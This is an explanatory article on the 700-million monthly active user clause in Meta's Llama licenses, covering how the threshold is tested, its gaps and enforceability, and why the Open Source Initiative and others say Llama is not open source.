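# The 700-million monthly active user clause in Meta's Llama license

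## Llama, its license and the meaning of open source

Llama is a family of large language models, AI systems that read and write text. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released it in several versions between February 2023 and April 2025. From Llama 2 onward, almost anyone could download the models for free and build products on them under Meta's own license, the Llama Community License. But a company with more than 700 million monthly active users (people who use its products or services in a given month) has to ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta may refuse. Meta nevertheless called Llama open source, and people who had spent years working on software licenses objected. The dispute is about what Meta released and what programmers had meant by "open source" for the previous 25 years.

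### Weights, and what it means to release them

A language model takes a sequence of words and predicts the next one. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers that start out random. During training, a computer runs the model over a large body of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's technical paper on the second version of Llama, reports training on two trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest model had 70 billion weights and took about 1.7 million graphics-processor hours to train.

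Training produces a file of numbers. At two bytes per number, the 70-billion-parameter version takes up roughly 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Anyone who has the file, the code to run it and good enough hardware has a working model without having paid for the training.

Most companies with leading models keep the weights to themselves. Customers send text to the company's servers through an app or a programming interface and get text back, so the company can watch for misuse and fix a fault for everyone at once. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, people who download such a model can run it on their own machines, study it, adapt it and share it. They can also remove its safeguards far more easily than users of a closed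 model can. The developer cannot take a release back, because deleting the copy on a hosting site does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

Developers were publishing weights long before Llama. *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), from the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, traces the practice to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. OpenAI released the weights of its first GPT model in 2018. It initially withheld those of GPT-2, then released them nine months later.

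### Why weights come with a license

The author of a program normally holds the copyright in it, and other people need the author's permission to copy or adapt it. A license gives that permission and sets any conditions. Publishing a file online does not grant a license, so someone can have the file without having permission to use it. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reports that about half of the AI models it covered had no license, which made it hard for users to tell what they were allowed to do.

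It is also uncertain whether copyright applies to model weights. As of September 2026, RedMonk still described the question as unsettled. Copyright traditionally protects what people write or draw, and no person chose the billions of numbers that make up the weights. If copyright turns out not to cover them, a license that relies on copyright alone would have no legal basis.

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* relies on more than copyright. It lists "trained model weights" among the licensed materials and grants permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights", whatever those may be. It is also a contract. Under its terms, people agree to be bound by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the materials. It is less clear whether a court would enforce those terms against someone who got the file from a stranger and never clicked anything. A company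 planning to build a product on Llama is unlikely to want to test that in court, so in practice it needs the license.

### From Llama 1 to Llama 2

Meta was much more guarded with its first Llama model. *Introducing LLaMA*, Meta's blog post of February 24, 2023, presented the model in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Meta released the code for running it under the GPL, a standard open source license, but restricted access to the weights. Researchers had to apply for them, Meta decided case by case, and the license allowed only noncommercial use, with a focus on research. Meta said this was to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

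The arrangement held for about a week, until a user of the message board 4chan posted a link on March 3 through which anyone could download the weights. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

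Meta also tried to get the copies taken down. One of its notices described a posted copy as "a copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use", wording that leaves open whether copyright applies. The notices could remove particular copies but could not undo the leak. Guzman (2023) observed in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that anyone could now download the model, tamper with it and use it however they wished. People who did so had no license, which mattered a good deal to a business but probably very little to an anonymous hobbyist.

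Less than five months later, on July 18, 2023, Meta itself released Llama 2 to the public. Microsoft, its "preferred partner" for the launch, offered the model through its Azure cloud service. It was also available through Amazon's cloud and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The announcement, Meta (2023), *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama*, mentions more than 100,000 requests from researchers for access to Llama 1 but not the leak.

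This time the weights were free for commercial use as well as research. Meta released base models and versions tuned for conversation, each in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Touvron and colleagues had also trained a 34-billion-weight version but held it back because they had not had enough time to test its safety.

The new license gave users broad rights to copy, modify and redistribute the models without paying royalties. Besides the user threshold, it required users to follow Meta's Acceptable Use Policy, which forbids uses including fraud, malware, military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure. It also barred them from using Llama 2 or its output to improve a competing language model.

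Meta still called the release open source. Its announcement introduces Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source large language model". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that open source "drives innovation" by letting far more developers work with new technology. On launch day, Robison (2023) contrasted his remarks with the user threshold in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*. Touvron and colleagues are a bit more careful in the technical paper. They mostly write of an "open release", though in places they compare their models with "other open-source" ones, which implies that Llama 2 is open source too.

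The announcement also presents Llama 2 as a continuation of Meta's earlier work. It cites React, a tool for building web pages, and PyTorch, software that much of the AI field uses. Meta developed both and gave them away. But both carry short, standard licenses that, unlike Llama 2's, don't limit how many users a company may have.

### What open source meant in software

Programmers had been sharing source code, the human-readable text of a program, for decades before anyone called it open source. According to the Open Source Initiative (2006), Christine Peterson suggested the name on February 3, 1998, at a meeting in Palo Alto, California. The software company Netscape had shortly before announced that it would publish the code of its web browser, and the group at the meeting wanted to persuade other businesses to do the same. They wanted a more practical name than "free software", which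 sounded philosophical and political.

Later that month Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, to explain and protect the new label. To define what counted as open source, they used guidelines on free software that Perens had drafted and that the volunteers behind Debian, a free operating system, had adopted in 1997. OSI revised the text, took out the references to Debian and called the result the Open Source Definition.

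The Definition is a list of criteria, ten of them today, that a license has to meet. People who write a new license can submit it to OSI, which approves it if it meets the criteria. OSI published its first list of approved licenses in 1999, and governments and standards bodies now refer to that list. The Definition has no legal force of its own, and Perens did not intend it as a legal document. It matters because so many programmers, companies and public bodies accept it.

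Several of the criteria are what most people would guess. Anyone may pass on or sell copies, the source code must be available, and users may modify the program and distribute their modified versions. In his *Analysis of the Open Source Definition* (1999), a commentary on the first version, Perens insisted that all the terms apply together and in every case, so a license that meets only nine of the ten criteria is not open source.

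Two of the criteria matter most for Llama. Under point 5, a license must not discriminate against any person or group. Perens's example is an electronics design program from the University of California, Berkeley, whose license barred the South African police from using it. Perens thought the sentiment laudable during apartheid but ruled the clause out anyway. One problem was that people who had built on the program still had to include the ban in their own versions after apartheid ended.

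The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) applies this principle even to export controls, which are laws that prohibit sending some kinds of software to certain countries. An open source license may remind users of these laws, but it may not make the restriction one of its own terms.

Under point 6 of the Definition, a license may not keep anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative's verdict on Llama 2, uses the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, as an example of what this rule makes possible. The kernel runs in medical devices, airplanes and rockets, and the makers of those machines did not have to ask whether the license covered their industry.

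Perens wrote that under the rule, the same software must be equally usable by an abortion clinic and by an anti-abortion organization, and acknowledged that some people found this extremely offensive. According to OSI's commentary, the rule's main purpose was to stop licenses from excluding commercial users, whom OSI wanted in the community. Neither point 5 nor point 6 mentions the size of a company or the number of its users.

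### Source-available and open-weight

Many companies want the benefits of publishing their code without meeting all ten criteria. They let people read and use it, often for free, but restrict who may use it or for what. This is usually called source-available. Robison noted in 2023 that such releases were becoming more common, and that open source experts thought any limit on use contradicted the term "open source". The difference may never matter to a small firm unless it wants to do something the license rules out or becomes the kind of company the restriction was aimed at.

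"Source-available" and "open source" describe the terms of a model's license, while "open-weight" means that the developer has released the model's weights, which it can do under either kind of license. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has used both kinds within a single model line. RedMonk reports that the 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max comes under Apache, a standard open source license, while the 2.4-trillion-parameter version comes under a source-available license that limits commercial use.

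Some definitions of "open-weight" are narrower. On May 29, 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a non-binding set of labels that OSI had helped to draft. Under these labels, a model counts as "Open Weights" only if it has an open source license, and as "Weights Available" if its license restricts use, for instance on commercial or geographical grounds. The distinction is useful, but the older, looser usage is still common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies Llama 4 as "open-weight", and every Llama since Llama 2 has been open-weight in that sense.

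People also disagree about whether releasing a model's weights is enough to make it open source, whatever its license says. The Open Source Initiative notes that an open-weight release leaves out the training code and training data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model or find out where its biases came from. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open source projects, has compared weights to compiled binaries, the machine-readable form of a program, which people can run but not easily read. The comparison is not exact, because developers routinely modify weights by training them further. Still, it explains why some critics would object to calling Llama open source even if its license had no conditions.

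The user threshold raises a simpler question, which would also apply to an ordinary program, of whether a license can be open source if it is free for almost everyone but not for the largest companies. Students and start-ups could use Llama 2 at no cost, with wide freedom to change it and sell what they made with it. A handful of the world's largest companies had no rights to it unless Meta agreed.

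## What the clause says and whom it binds

The user threshold is a single sentence in Section 2 of the Llama 2 license, "Additional Commercial Terms". It applies to the number of users a company had in the calendar month before Meta released the model. The rule is often shortened to "free for companies with fewer than 700 million users", which is close, but the actual wording has some odd results.

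### How the test works

The version release date at the top of the Llama 2 license is July 18, 2023, so only a company's user count for June 2023 matters. A company that downloads the model in 2026 still has to look up how many users it had that month.

The count covers users of everything the company offers, including products that don't use Llama. Suppose a company runs a photo app with a billion users and wants Llama to sort invoices for its accountants. Even if only twenty people would use the tool, the photo app puts the company over the threshold. The company could not avoid this by having a small subsidiary download the model, because affiliates' users count too, or by paying a contractor to run the app, because the text covers products made available "by or for" the licensee. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a help page for developers, users of a company's hardware devices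 also count, so a phone maker would have to include its phone users.

A company over the threshold has no rights under the license until Meta grants them, so strictly speaking it may not even test the model while it waits for an answer. The clause has no exception for research, despite the word "Commercial" in its heading. Meta decides "in its sole discretion", so it can refuse without giving a reason, and the text sets no deadline or price. The Verge's *The biggest AI release since ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Meta was not disclosing its criteria or what it would charge.

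Section 1(b)(ii) exempts from the clause anyone who receives Llama from a licensee "as part of an integrated end user product". If a small firm builds a customer-service program on Llama 2 and sells it to Apple, Apple can use the program without asking Meta. The exemption probably helps the small firm most, since it would otherwise have to turn away its biggest customers.

Meta did not define "integrated end user product". A finished app clearly qualifies, but raw access to the model through a programming interface probably doesn't, because developers use that to build their own products. Read literally, the exception frees the recipient from Section 2 altogether, even if the recipient extracts the weights from the program and builds something else with them. Meta would surely argue that the exception covers only use of the program.

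### Companies that pass 700 million later

Section 2 applies only to companies that had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the release. It does not apply to a company that passes 700 million afterwards, as The Verge pointed out within days of the launch. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 2 is a free open-source alternative to ChatGPT* described the model as free for commercial use "with up to 700 million active users per month", which sounds like a limit that a growing company could later reach.

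Suppose a company had 600 million monthly active users in June 2023 and 800 million in March 2024. It was under the threshold in the month before Llama 2 came out, so it can use Llama 2 without requesting separate permission from Meta, however much it grows. Meta released Llama 3 on April 18, 2024, so the March figure applies to that model. The company therefore needs Meta's permission to use Llama 3, but it can keep using Llama 2.

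A company that fell from 720 million users in June 2023 to 500 million the following March still needs Meta's permission to use Llama 2, but not to use the newer Llama 3. An independent company founded in August 2023 had no users in June, so it could use Llama 2 even if it later passed 700 million users.

A start-up can therefore build on one version of Llama without worrying that success will cost it the license. It has no such assurance about the next version. Meta reissued the license each time and kept Section 2 the same except for the version's name. Mitchell (2024), in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, marked up the differences between those two licenses and shows no other change in the section. The same sentence appears in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). Only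 the date moves, and with it the month tested:

| Version | Date printed in the license | Month tested | Limit on monthly active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 18, 2023 | June 2023 | 700 million |
| Llama 3 | April 18, 2024 | March 2024 | 700 million |
| Llama 3.1 | July 23, 2024 | June 2024 | 700 million |
| Llama 3.2 | September 25, 2024 | August 2024 | 700 million |
| Llama 3.3 | December 6, 2024 | November 2024 | 700 million |
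| Llama 4 | April 5, 2025 | March 2025 | 700 million |

In a small drafting slip, the Llama 4 license gives an "Effective Date" in its heading but still refers to the release date in Section 2. Both dates fall in the same April, so the user threshold applies to March either way. Meta did not carry the clause over to Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from 2026, which is under the Apache license (Willison, 2026).

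### What Meta left undefined

The license defines "Documentation" but not "monthly active users" or "affiliates". Meta's FAQ describes monthly active users as those who "access or use" a company's products and services, but it doesn't specify whether someone who visits a website once without an account counts, or how to count one person with three accounts.

A bigger problem is that Section 2 does not specify how to count people who use more than one of a licensee's products. If a company has two apps with the same 400 million users, it has 800 million users if it adds the two figures and 400 million if it counts each person once. Meta makes this distinction in its own reporting. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023), its finance chief, Susan Li, gave Facebook's monthly active users as 3.03 billion and separately estimated that 3.88 billion people used at least one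 of Meta's apps.

The text is also unclear about acquisitions. Suppose Google buys a start-up in 2025 that has been using Llama 2 since the launch. Google was not the start-up's affiliate in June 2023, but it is now, and the license does not specify which date matters. Because everything else in the sentence refers to the release date, the start-up could reasonably argue that it may keep using Llama 2. Google's own engineers would have a weaker case, because if they started using Llama 2 on Google's behalf, Google would be the licensee, and it was over the threshold in June 2023. The start-up could not transfer its rights to Google, because the license is "non-transferable".

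Contracts often define affiliates as companies under common control. Without a definition, people could argue about whether a large investor, such as Microsoft in OpenAI in 2023, counts as an affiliate. But most of these gaps matter only to companies near the threshold, and Google, for example, was clearly over it.

### Who was over the threshold in 2023

Few companies had enough users for the clause to apply to them. On launch day Robison gave figures for three services. Snapchat had reached 750 million monthly users earlier in the year, the research firm Insider Intelligence projected 834.3 million for TikTok in 2023, and WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, had reached 700 million in 2016. None of these figures is a count for June 2023, but that matters mainly for Snapchat, which was closest to the threshold.

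Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023) listed Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft among the companies bound by the clause, and quoted the technology analyst Ben Thompson on the messaging app Telegram, which had just passed 800 million users. Twitter was free to use the model because it was under the 700-million limit, with 528 million users according to leaked screenshots cited by The Verge.

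OpenAI was probably under the threshold. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Robison that ChatGPT had only recently reached 100 million monthly users. Unless Microsoft counted as an affiliate, Section 2 did not keep OpenAI from using Llama 2, and ChatGPT's later growth doesn't change that. The separate ban on using Llama 2 to improve other language models was a much bigger obstacle.

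### Keeping rivals out, or charging resellers

Analysts mostly saw the clause as a way to keep competitors out. Rajesh Kandaswamy of the research firm Gartner told Robison that Meta seemed to want to stop its large rivals from benefiting from its work. Andrew Cornwall of Forrester, another research firm, thought the clause would encourage cooperation from partners "too big to sue or buy".

The Verge argued that the real targets were large independent companies such as Snap and Telegram, because Google and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had their own models and were hurt less. Snap was paying OpenAI to power its chatbot, My AI, and might have wanted a free alternative. Telegram's chatbot platform for businesses competed with WhatsApp's.

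Meta declined to comment for Robison's article in Fortune. Meta spokesperson Nisha Deo told The Verge that the company wanted to help companies with limited resources and that Llama 2 was "free for the vast majority of users". That was true, but it doesn't explain why the largest companies have to ask Meta for a license.

Zuckerberg gave a fuller answer on Meta's earnings call of July 26, eight days after the launch. When an analyst asked whether Llama 2 might lead Meta to sell more to businesses, Zuckerberg replied that Meta had no public cloud service and wasn't planning one. He said the clause was for the largest companies, "specifically ones that are going to have public cloud offerings". If Microsoft, Amazon or Google resold Llama, Meta thought it should get part of the revenue, and it had already started making such deals "a little bit". Zuckerberg did not expect them to bring in much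 in the near term. Li added that Llama would not become a separate line in Meta's revenue.

Meta paid to train Llama, and it plausibly wanted a share of what cloud companies earn when customers run the model on their machines. But that motive doesn't fully explain Section 2, which does not mention clouds or reselling. The clause covers Snap and Telegram, whose main business is messaging, and misses smaller hosts such as Groq and Databricks, which presumably have nowhere near 700 million users. If Meta had cared only about resellers, it could have required a separate license from anyone selling access to the model. The wording it chose also lets it refuse Llama to its biggest rivals in social media, and someone at Meta very likely knew that.

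### Deals with companies that host Llama

More evidence of revenue sharing came from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by authors who accused Meta of training Llama on pirated copies of their books. The Daily Star's *Meta's Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals* dates the newly unredacted filing to March 19, 2025. According to the authors' lawyers, Meta "shares a percentage of the revenue" that hosting companies earn from Llama's users.

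TechCrunch's *Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (2025) compares these agreements with a July 2024 blog post in which Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to Llama was not Meta's business model. The agreements and his statement can be consistent, because a share of the hosts' income could be worth having without being Meta's main source of revenue. In the quarter before Llama 2 came out, advertising brought in $31.5 billion of Meta's $32.0 billion in revenue.

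The filing does not identify the hosts that pay. Meta lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as hosts, but also many smaller companies that would not have had to negotiate under Section 2. In its *Order on Sealing Requests* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the parties redact the names of entities with which Meta was "partnering or negotiating". The order does not make clear whether those entities include Llama's hosts.

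How much the hosts pay is also unknown. The same court's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) cites Meta's estimate of $2 billion to $3 billion in revenue from generative AI in 2025, but that covers everything Meta does with the technology. Meta's *With 10x growth since 2023, Llama is the leading engine of AI* (2024) reports that monthly use of Llama at some of the company's largest cloud partners rose tenfold between January and July 2024.

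No company appears to have published a license that it obtained under Section 2. Microsoft, Amazon and Google almost certainly have permission in some form, since all three were over the threshold and Meta names their cloud services as places to get Llama. It is not publicly known whether Snap or Telegram ever asked for a license.

### Whether Meta could enforce it

If a company over the threshold used Llama without permission, Meta might have trouble stopping it in court. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that many of the terms attached to AI models are probably unenforceable.

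They think copyright probably does not apply to weights, though the question is unsettled. Their reason is that weights are functional, since they amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. If that is right, a company that copies Llama's weights without permission does not infringe copyright in them, however many users it has. Meta has a stronger copyright claim to the code it releases with the weights, but people who have the weights can usually write their own software to run them without much difficulty.

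Meta could also sue for breach of contract, most easily if the company had clicked "I Accept". But Section 2 is an awkward basis for such a claim because it contains no explicit promise not to use the model, although a court might infer one. It requires the company to request a license and withholds any rights until Meta grants one.

Even if the license is a valid contract, Meta might not be able to enforce it. Under a doctrine called preemption, federal copyright law can override state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley report that some US courts will not enforce a contract term that forbids copying something copyright does not protect, while other courts are more willing to do so. The Llama license chooses California law and California courts, so a dispute would probably depend on how judges there treat preemption.

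Henderson and Lemley expect terms that restrict competition to be harder to enforce than terms against harmful uses, because antitrust law and the doctrine of copyright misuse may also invalidate them. Their examples include the ban in Llama 2's license on using the model to improve rival models. Section 2 seems easier to defend because it does not stop anyone from building a competing model, and businesses are usually free to choose whom they supply.

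As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms. Some developers had suspended users' accounts, which does little against someone who already has the weights. Meta sent takedown notices over the leaked Llama 1 before the Llama Community License existed. Meta provides an email address for reporting "unlicensed uses" of Llama 2 and Llama 3, but there is no public record of it suing anyone under Section 2.

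Meta may never need to enforce the clause. The companies over the user threshold are few and easy to find, and they have legal departments that read licenses. Most of them can also afford to train their own model or buy access to someone else's. Terms against fraud or malware are harder to enforce because they apply to huge numbers of people, many of them anonymous, and pursuing them all would be expensive.

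## Why the Open Source Initiative and others say Llama is not open source

Two days after Meta released Llama 2, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published a post disputing Meta's description of the model as open source. OSI welcomed easier access to powerful AI systems but wrote that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". OSI had asked Meta to correct the mistake, but Meta kept using the term. In early 2025, OSI made the same criticism of the Llama 3 licenses in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*.

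### The argument of 2023

OSI relied on points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition, which bar a license from discriminating against persons or groups and against fields of endeavor. Section 2 of the Llama 2 license conflicts with point 5, which protects any group, because it denies companies with more than 700 million monthly active users rights that everyone else gets. The Acceptable Use Policy conflicts with point 6 because it forbids every user from using the model for certain purposes.

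Both points rest on the idea that users of open source software can decide for themselves how and where to use it, "without the need to engage with another party". A company over the threshold has to engage with Meta before it may do anything with the model. *Meta's new 'open source' Llama 2 AI model isn't so open* (Hays and Chan, 2023) reports a practical objection from Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director. The other party may one day be unreachable, and if Meta ceased to exist, nobody could grant the permission that Section 2 requires.

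Maffulli's other examples are weaker because the clause does not bind companies that pass the threshold after the release, as a Meta spokesperson confirmed to Hays and Chan. Vaughan-Nichols (2023), in *Meta can call Llama 2 open source as much as it likes*, quotes him as suggesting that the clause would apply to a start-up that grew as big as Amazon or Google, and that people would need Meta's permission to build a tool that might solve world hunger. A start-up could build such a tool with Llama 2, and grow that large, without asking Meta's permission.

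Section 2 arguably fails point 7 of the Definition as well, though OSI did not cite it. Point 7 says everyone who receives a copy must get the same rights without having to agree to an additional license, but Section 2 requires the largest companies to get one.

OSI objected to Meta calling Llama open source, not to its wish to limit the use of Llama "for competitive purposes". As Hays and Chan noted, critics had already pointed out that new licenses from MongoDB, Redis, Confluent and Elastic were not open source. Those companies had changed their licenses to stop companies such as Amazon from selling their software. Meta could have met OSI's objection by dropping "open source" from its announcement, without changing the license or giving Google anything.

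The clause affects very few companies. Nathan Lambert, a Hugging Face researcher, told Robison that it would be "extremely exciting" to see machine learning products become big enough for the clause to matter much. But the Definition has no exception for clauses that exclude only a small group. Perens rejected a clause against the South African police even though it excluded a single organization. Facebook's own servers run on Linux. Vaughan-Nichols quotes Stephen O'Grady, a co-founder of RedMonk, asking people to imagine that Linux was open source "unless you worked at Facebook".

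### Forbidden uses

Every version of the Llama Community License makes the Acceptable Use Policy part of its terms. Much of Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) concerns conduct that is illegal almost everywhere, such as human trafficking and fraud. But it also prohibits using the model for legal and useful work, including the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery" and work involving "regulated/controlled substances", which on a literal reading include morphine.

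Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electric company in Burlington that wants help managing the city's grid. Meta would not allow this use. The company could presumably use Llama to answer customers' emails, because the ban covers only operating the infrastructure.

OSI objected that some of the forbidden uses "might be highly beneficial to society", and that nobody can know in advance what people will do with a technology. It also questioned the rule that users must obey the law, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust. A journalist who used Llama to write about corruption in a country that bans such reporting would break both the law and the license.

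Karen Sandler, head of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects, thought the bans were too broad and subjective. In Vaughan-Nichols's article, she asked whether a mass email might count as spam, or critical reporting as defamation. She also had not noticed any public drafting or comment process, which she considered necessary for a serious new license.

A Meta spokesperson defended the terms to Hays and Chan, saying the license balanced open access with "protections in place to help address potential misuse". Preventing misuse is a reason to have a use policy, but it does little to justify Section 2, because a company with a billion users is not obviously more likely to misuse a model than a company with a thousand. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* argues that even the use policy "has no teeth", since Meta cannot stop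 people from misusing weights they already have. The policy may still deter businesses that worry about being sued.

The policy may also protect Meta. In a discussion under Slashdot's *FSF* (2025), one reader suggested that a victim of harassment would rather sue Meta than a penniless harasser, and that the policy lets Meta reply that it never authorized the use. Another reader answered that the license already requires users to obey the law and to cover Meta's losses from such claims. The license contains both terms, but a promise to cover losses is worth little if the harasser can't pay.

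People whose work falls under a ban can email Meta, which considers requests "on a case-by-case basis". This makes the policy less rigid, and a hospital or a power company might well get a reasonable answer. But they still have to ask Meta for permission, as companies over the user threshold do.

### Outputs and model names

The Llama 2 license bans using the model or its output to improve "any other large language model". A shop could build an assistant on Llama 2, for example, but could not use the assistant's answers to train a different model. The Llama 3 license has the same ban. The ban seems to fail point 6 by itself, because training language models is as much a field of endeavor as genetic research, but OSI did not mention it in 2023.

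Meta dropped the ban in Llama 3.1, as Mitchell's comparison of the licenses shows. Developers may now train other models on Llama's output, but the name of any such model they distribute must begin with "Llama". Meta's FAQ gives the example of a developer that trains its own model on a dataset written by the largest Llama 3.1 model. The developer has to call the new model something like "Llama Xxxx", even if it contains none of Llama's weights.

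Anyone who distributes a product that contains Llama must "prominently display" the words "Built with Llama", for instance on a website or an about page. Meta would not accept a mention on the last page of a four-page article. The Llama 3 license already included a version of both duties, while the Llama 2 license required only a copyright notice in a text file and a copy of the license.

Neither of OSI's posts relies on these requirements. Open source licenses often require credit, so "Built with Llama" is not very unusual. The naming rule is stranger because it applies to models that may contain nothing of Meta's, but developers can comply without asking permission, and the Llama 3.2 license grants them the trademark rights they need to do so. The rule restricts developers much less than the ban it replaced.

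### The European Union exclusion

In its second post, OSI wrote that the newer licenses excluded "any persons in the European Union" from using the model. That overstates the restriction, which covers only multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. Under the use policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4, Meta does not license these models to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. The exclusion does not apply to end users, so someone in Paris may use a chatbot that a Californian company has built on a multimodal Llama model.

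According to Meta's FAQ, the Californian company may sell its chatbot throughout the EU and have developers in its Paris office work on it. If those developers live in the EU, they are not allowed to use the same model for personal projects at home.

The effect depends on the version. Llama 3.3 handles only text, so nothing was excluded. The Llama 4 models all accept images, so European developers have no license for any of them. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum quoted the Llama 4 wording and concluded that "Europeans are excluded". This is true of European developers, but not of Europeans who use products that others build with the models.

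OSI's mistake does not help Meta much, because the actual exclusion still gives people fewer rights based on where they live, and point 5 prohibits that for every kind of model. OSI was also right that Meta gives no reason for the exclusion in the license.

### What other groups concluded

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) has its own test, which is whether users have four freedoms, starting with "freedom 0", the freedom to run a program for any purpose. In January 2025 it said of the Llama 3.1 license, as quoted by Slashdot, that "this is not a free software license and you should not use it". The FSF objected that the license gives Meta powers that only elected governments should exercise, through lawmaking. On this view, a software company should not use a license to forbid harassment, though a legislature may forbid it by law.

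The FSF evaluated whether Llama is free software, which does not directly settle whether it is open source. But freedom 0 and point 6 rule out the same kinds of terms, and OSI cited the evaluation with approval, adding that the license "fails in spectacular ways" to grant basic rights.

Other critics combined praise with objections. In July 2023, EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own language models, applauded Meta for its "most permissive license yet" but said it was "extremely sad" that Meta was spreading misinformation about the license, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* (2023). Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, an organization for the British open technology industry, called Llama 2 "a significant release of Open Technology" while noting that OSI had not approved the license. She later commended Meta's "direction of openness"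 but said that Llama 3 was not "100% open source", according to OpenUK's *ITPro reports on Llama 3 model as we see an industry shift* (2025). Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over open source AI claims* reports that she based her objection on the limits to commercial use.

Lambert's defense of Llama 2 is compatible with these objections. He told Robison that it was "not a fully open source system", but that it was far more open than other state-of-the-art language models released in the previous few years. That was a strong point in Meta's favor in July 2023, because OpenAI and Google were not releasing the weights of their best models.

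It became weaker as other companies released good models. By April 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought that Llama had "very real competition" from Google's Gemma 3, France's Mistral, and China's DeepSeek and Qwen. He thought Llama's license had become a liability because it was just restrictive enough to make some developers choose another model.

### The Open Source AI Definition and Meta's reply

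On October 28, 2024, OSI published version 1.0 of a separate standard, the Open Source AI Definition. It requires that people be able to use, study, modify and share the whole AI system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights and the code, and describe the training data in enough detail for others to build a similar system. Meta does not describe Llama's training data in that detail, so Llama would not meet the definition even if its license had no restrictions.

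Meta rejected the new standard. Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "There is no single open source AI definition," and adding that older definitions did not cover the complexities of current AI models. SiliconANGLE (2024) described the company as agreeing to disagree with OSI. Meta had taken a similar position a year earlier, when The Verge's *Meta’s AI research head wants open source licensing to change* (2023) reported criticism of the Llama 2 license.

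Meta has a point about training data, because the original Definition requires source code and it is not obvious what the source code of a language model is. In 2023, OSI itself left open whether the term "open source" could apply to such a model. Open source developers still disagree about how much data a company should have to release, and in November 2026 OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced a series of meetings on the future of the AI definition.

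Llama's license can be judged without settling any of this. In its second post, OSI wrote that there was "no need to bring up" the AI definition, because the license already fails freedom 0 and points 5 and 6. These requirements concern who may use something and for what, and they apply as easily to a file of weights as to a program. The Llama licenses also cover ordinary software, since they define each model to include the code for training and running it. Even if the original Definition applies only to software, this code does not meet it.

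The dates support OSI too. A message quoted in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (Jonathan, 2024) dates OSI's first post to July 20, 2023, fifteen months before the AI definition came out. OSI brought up this history in reply to people who had mixed criticism of the AI definition with the argument over Llama, and accused them of supporting Meta's "open washing", or passing off restricted products as open. The accusation seems unfair, since a person can think the AI definition is badly drafted and still agree with OSI about the license.

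A contributor to OSI's forum offered a more sympathetic account of Meta's position in *Case-in-Point*. Zuckerberg might believe that OSI's software definition does not apply to language models, and it is unclear whether open source licenses are legally valid for weights that copyright does not protect. But that legal uncertainty applies equally to weights under the Apache license, so it is a reason to doubt that any license works as intended and does not make Llama's terms more open.

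Meta has not used the label "open source" consistently. In January 2025 it advertised "open-source AI models" on its Llama website, according to text that a reader copied into the Slashdot discussion. But in its developer FAQ, Meta doesn't say yes or no to the question of whether Llama is open source. It describes the terms as "a bespoke commercial license", the phrase its spokesperson had used in 2023.

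### Removing one restriction at a time

Because the Llama licenses contain several restrictions, it is worth checking how much of OSI's verdict depends on the user threshold.

| Restriction | Versions | Point it fails |
|---|---|---|
| User threshold | Llama 2 to Llama 4 | 5 |
| Forbidden uses | Llama 2 to Llama 4 | 6 |
| Ban on improving other language models | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 6 |
| EU exclusion for multimodal models | Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 | 5 |
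| "Built with Llama" and naming duties | Llama 3 to Llama 4 | None that OSI cites |

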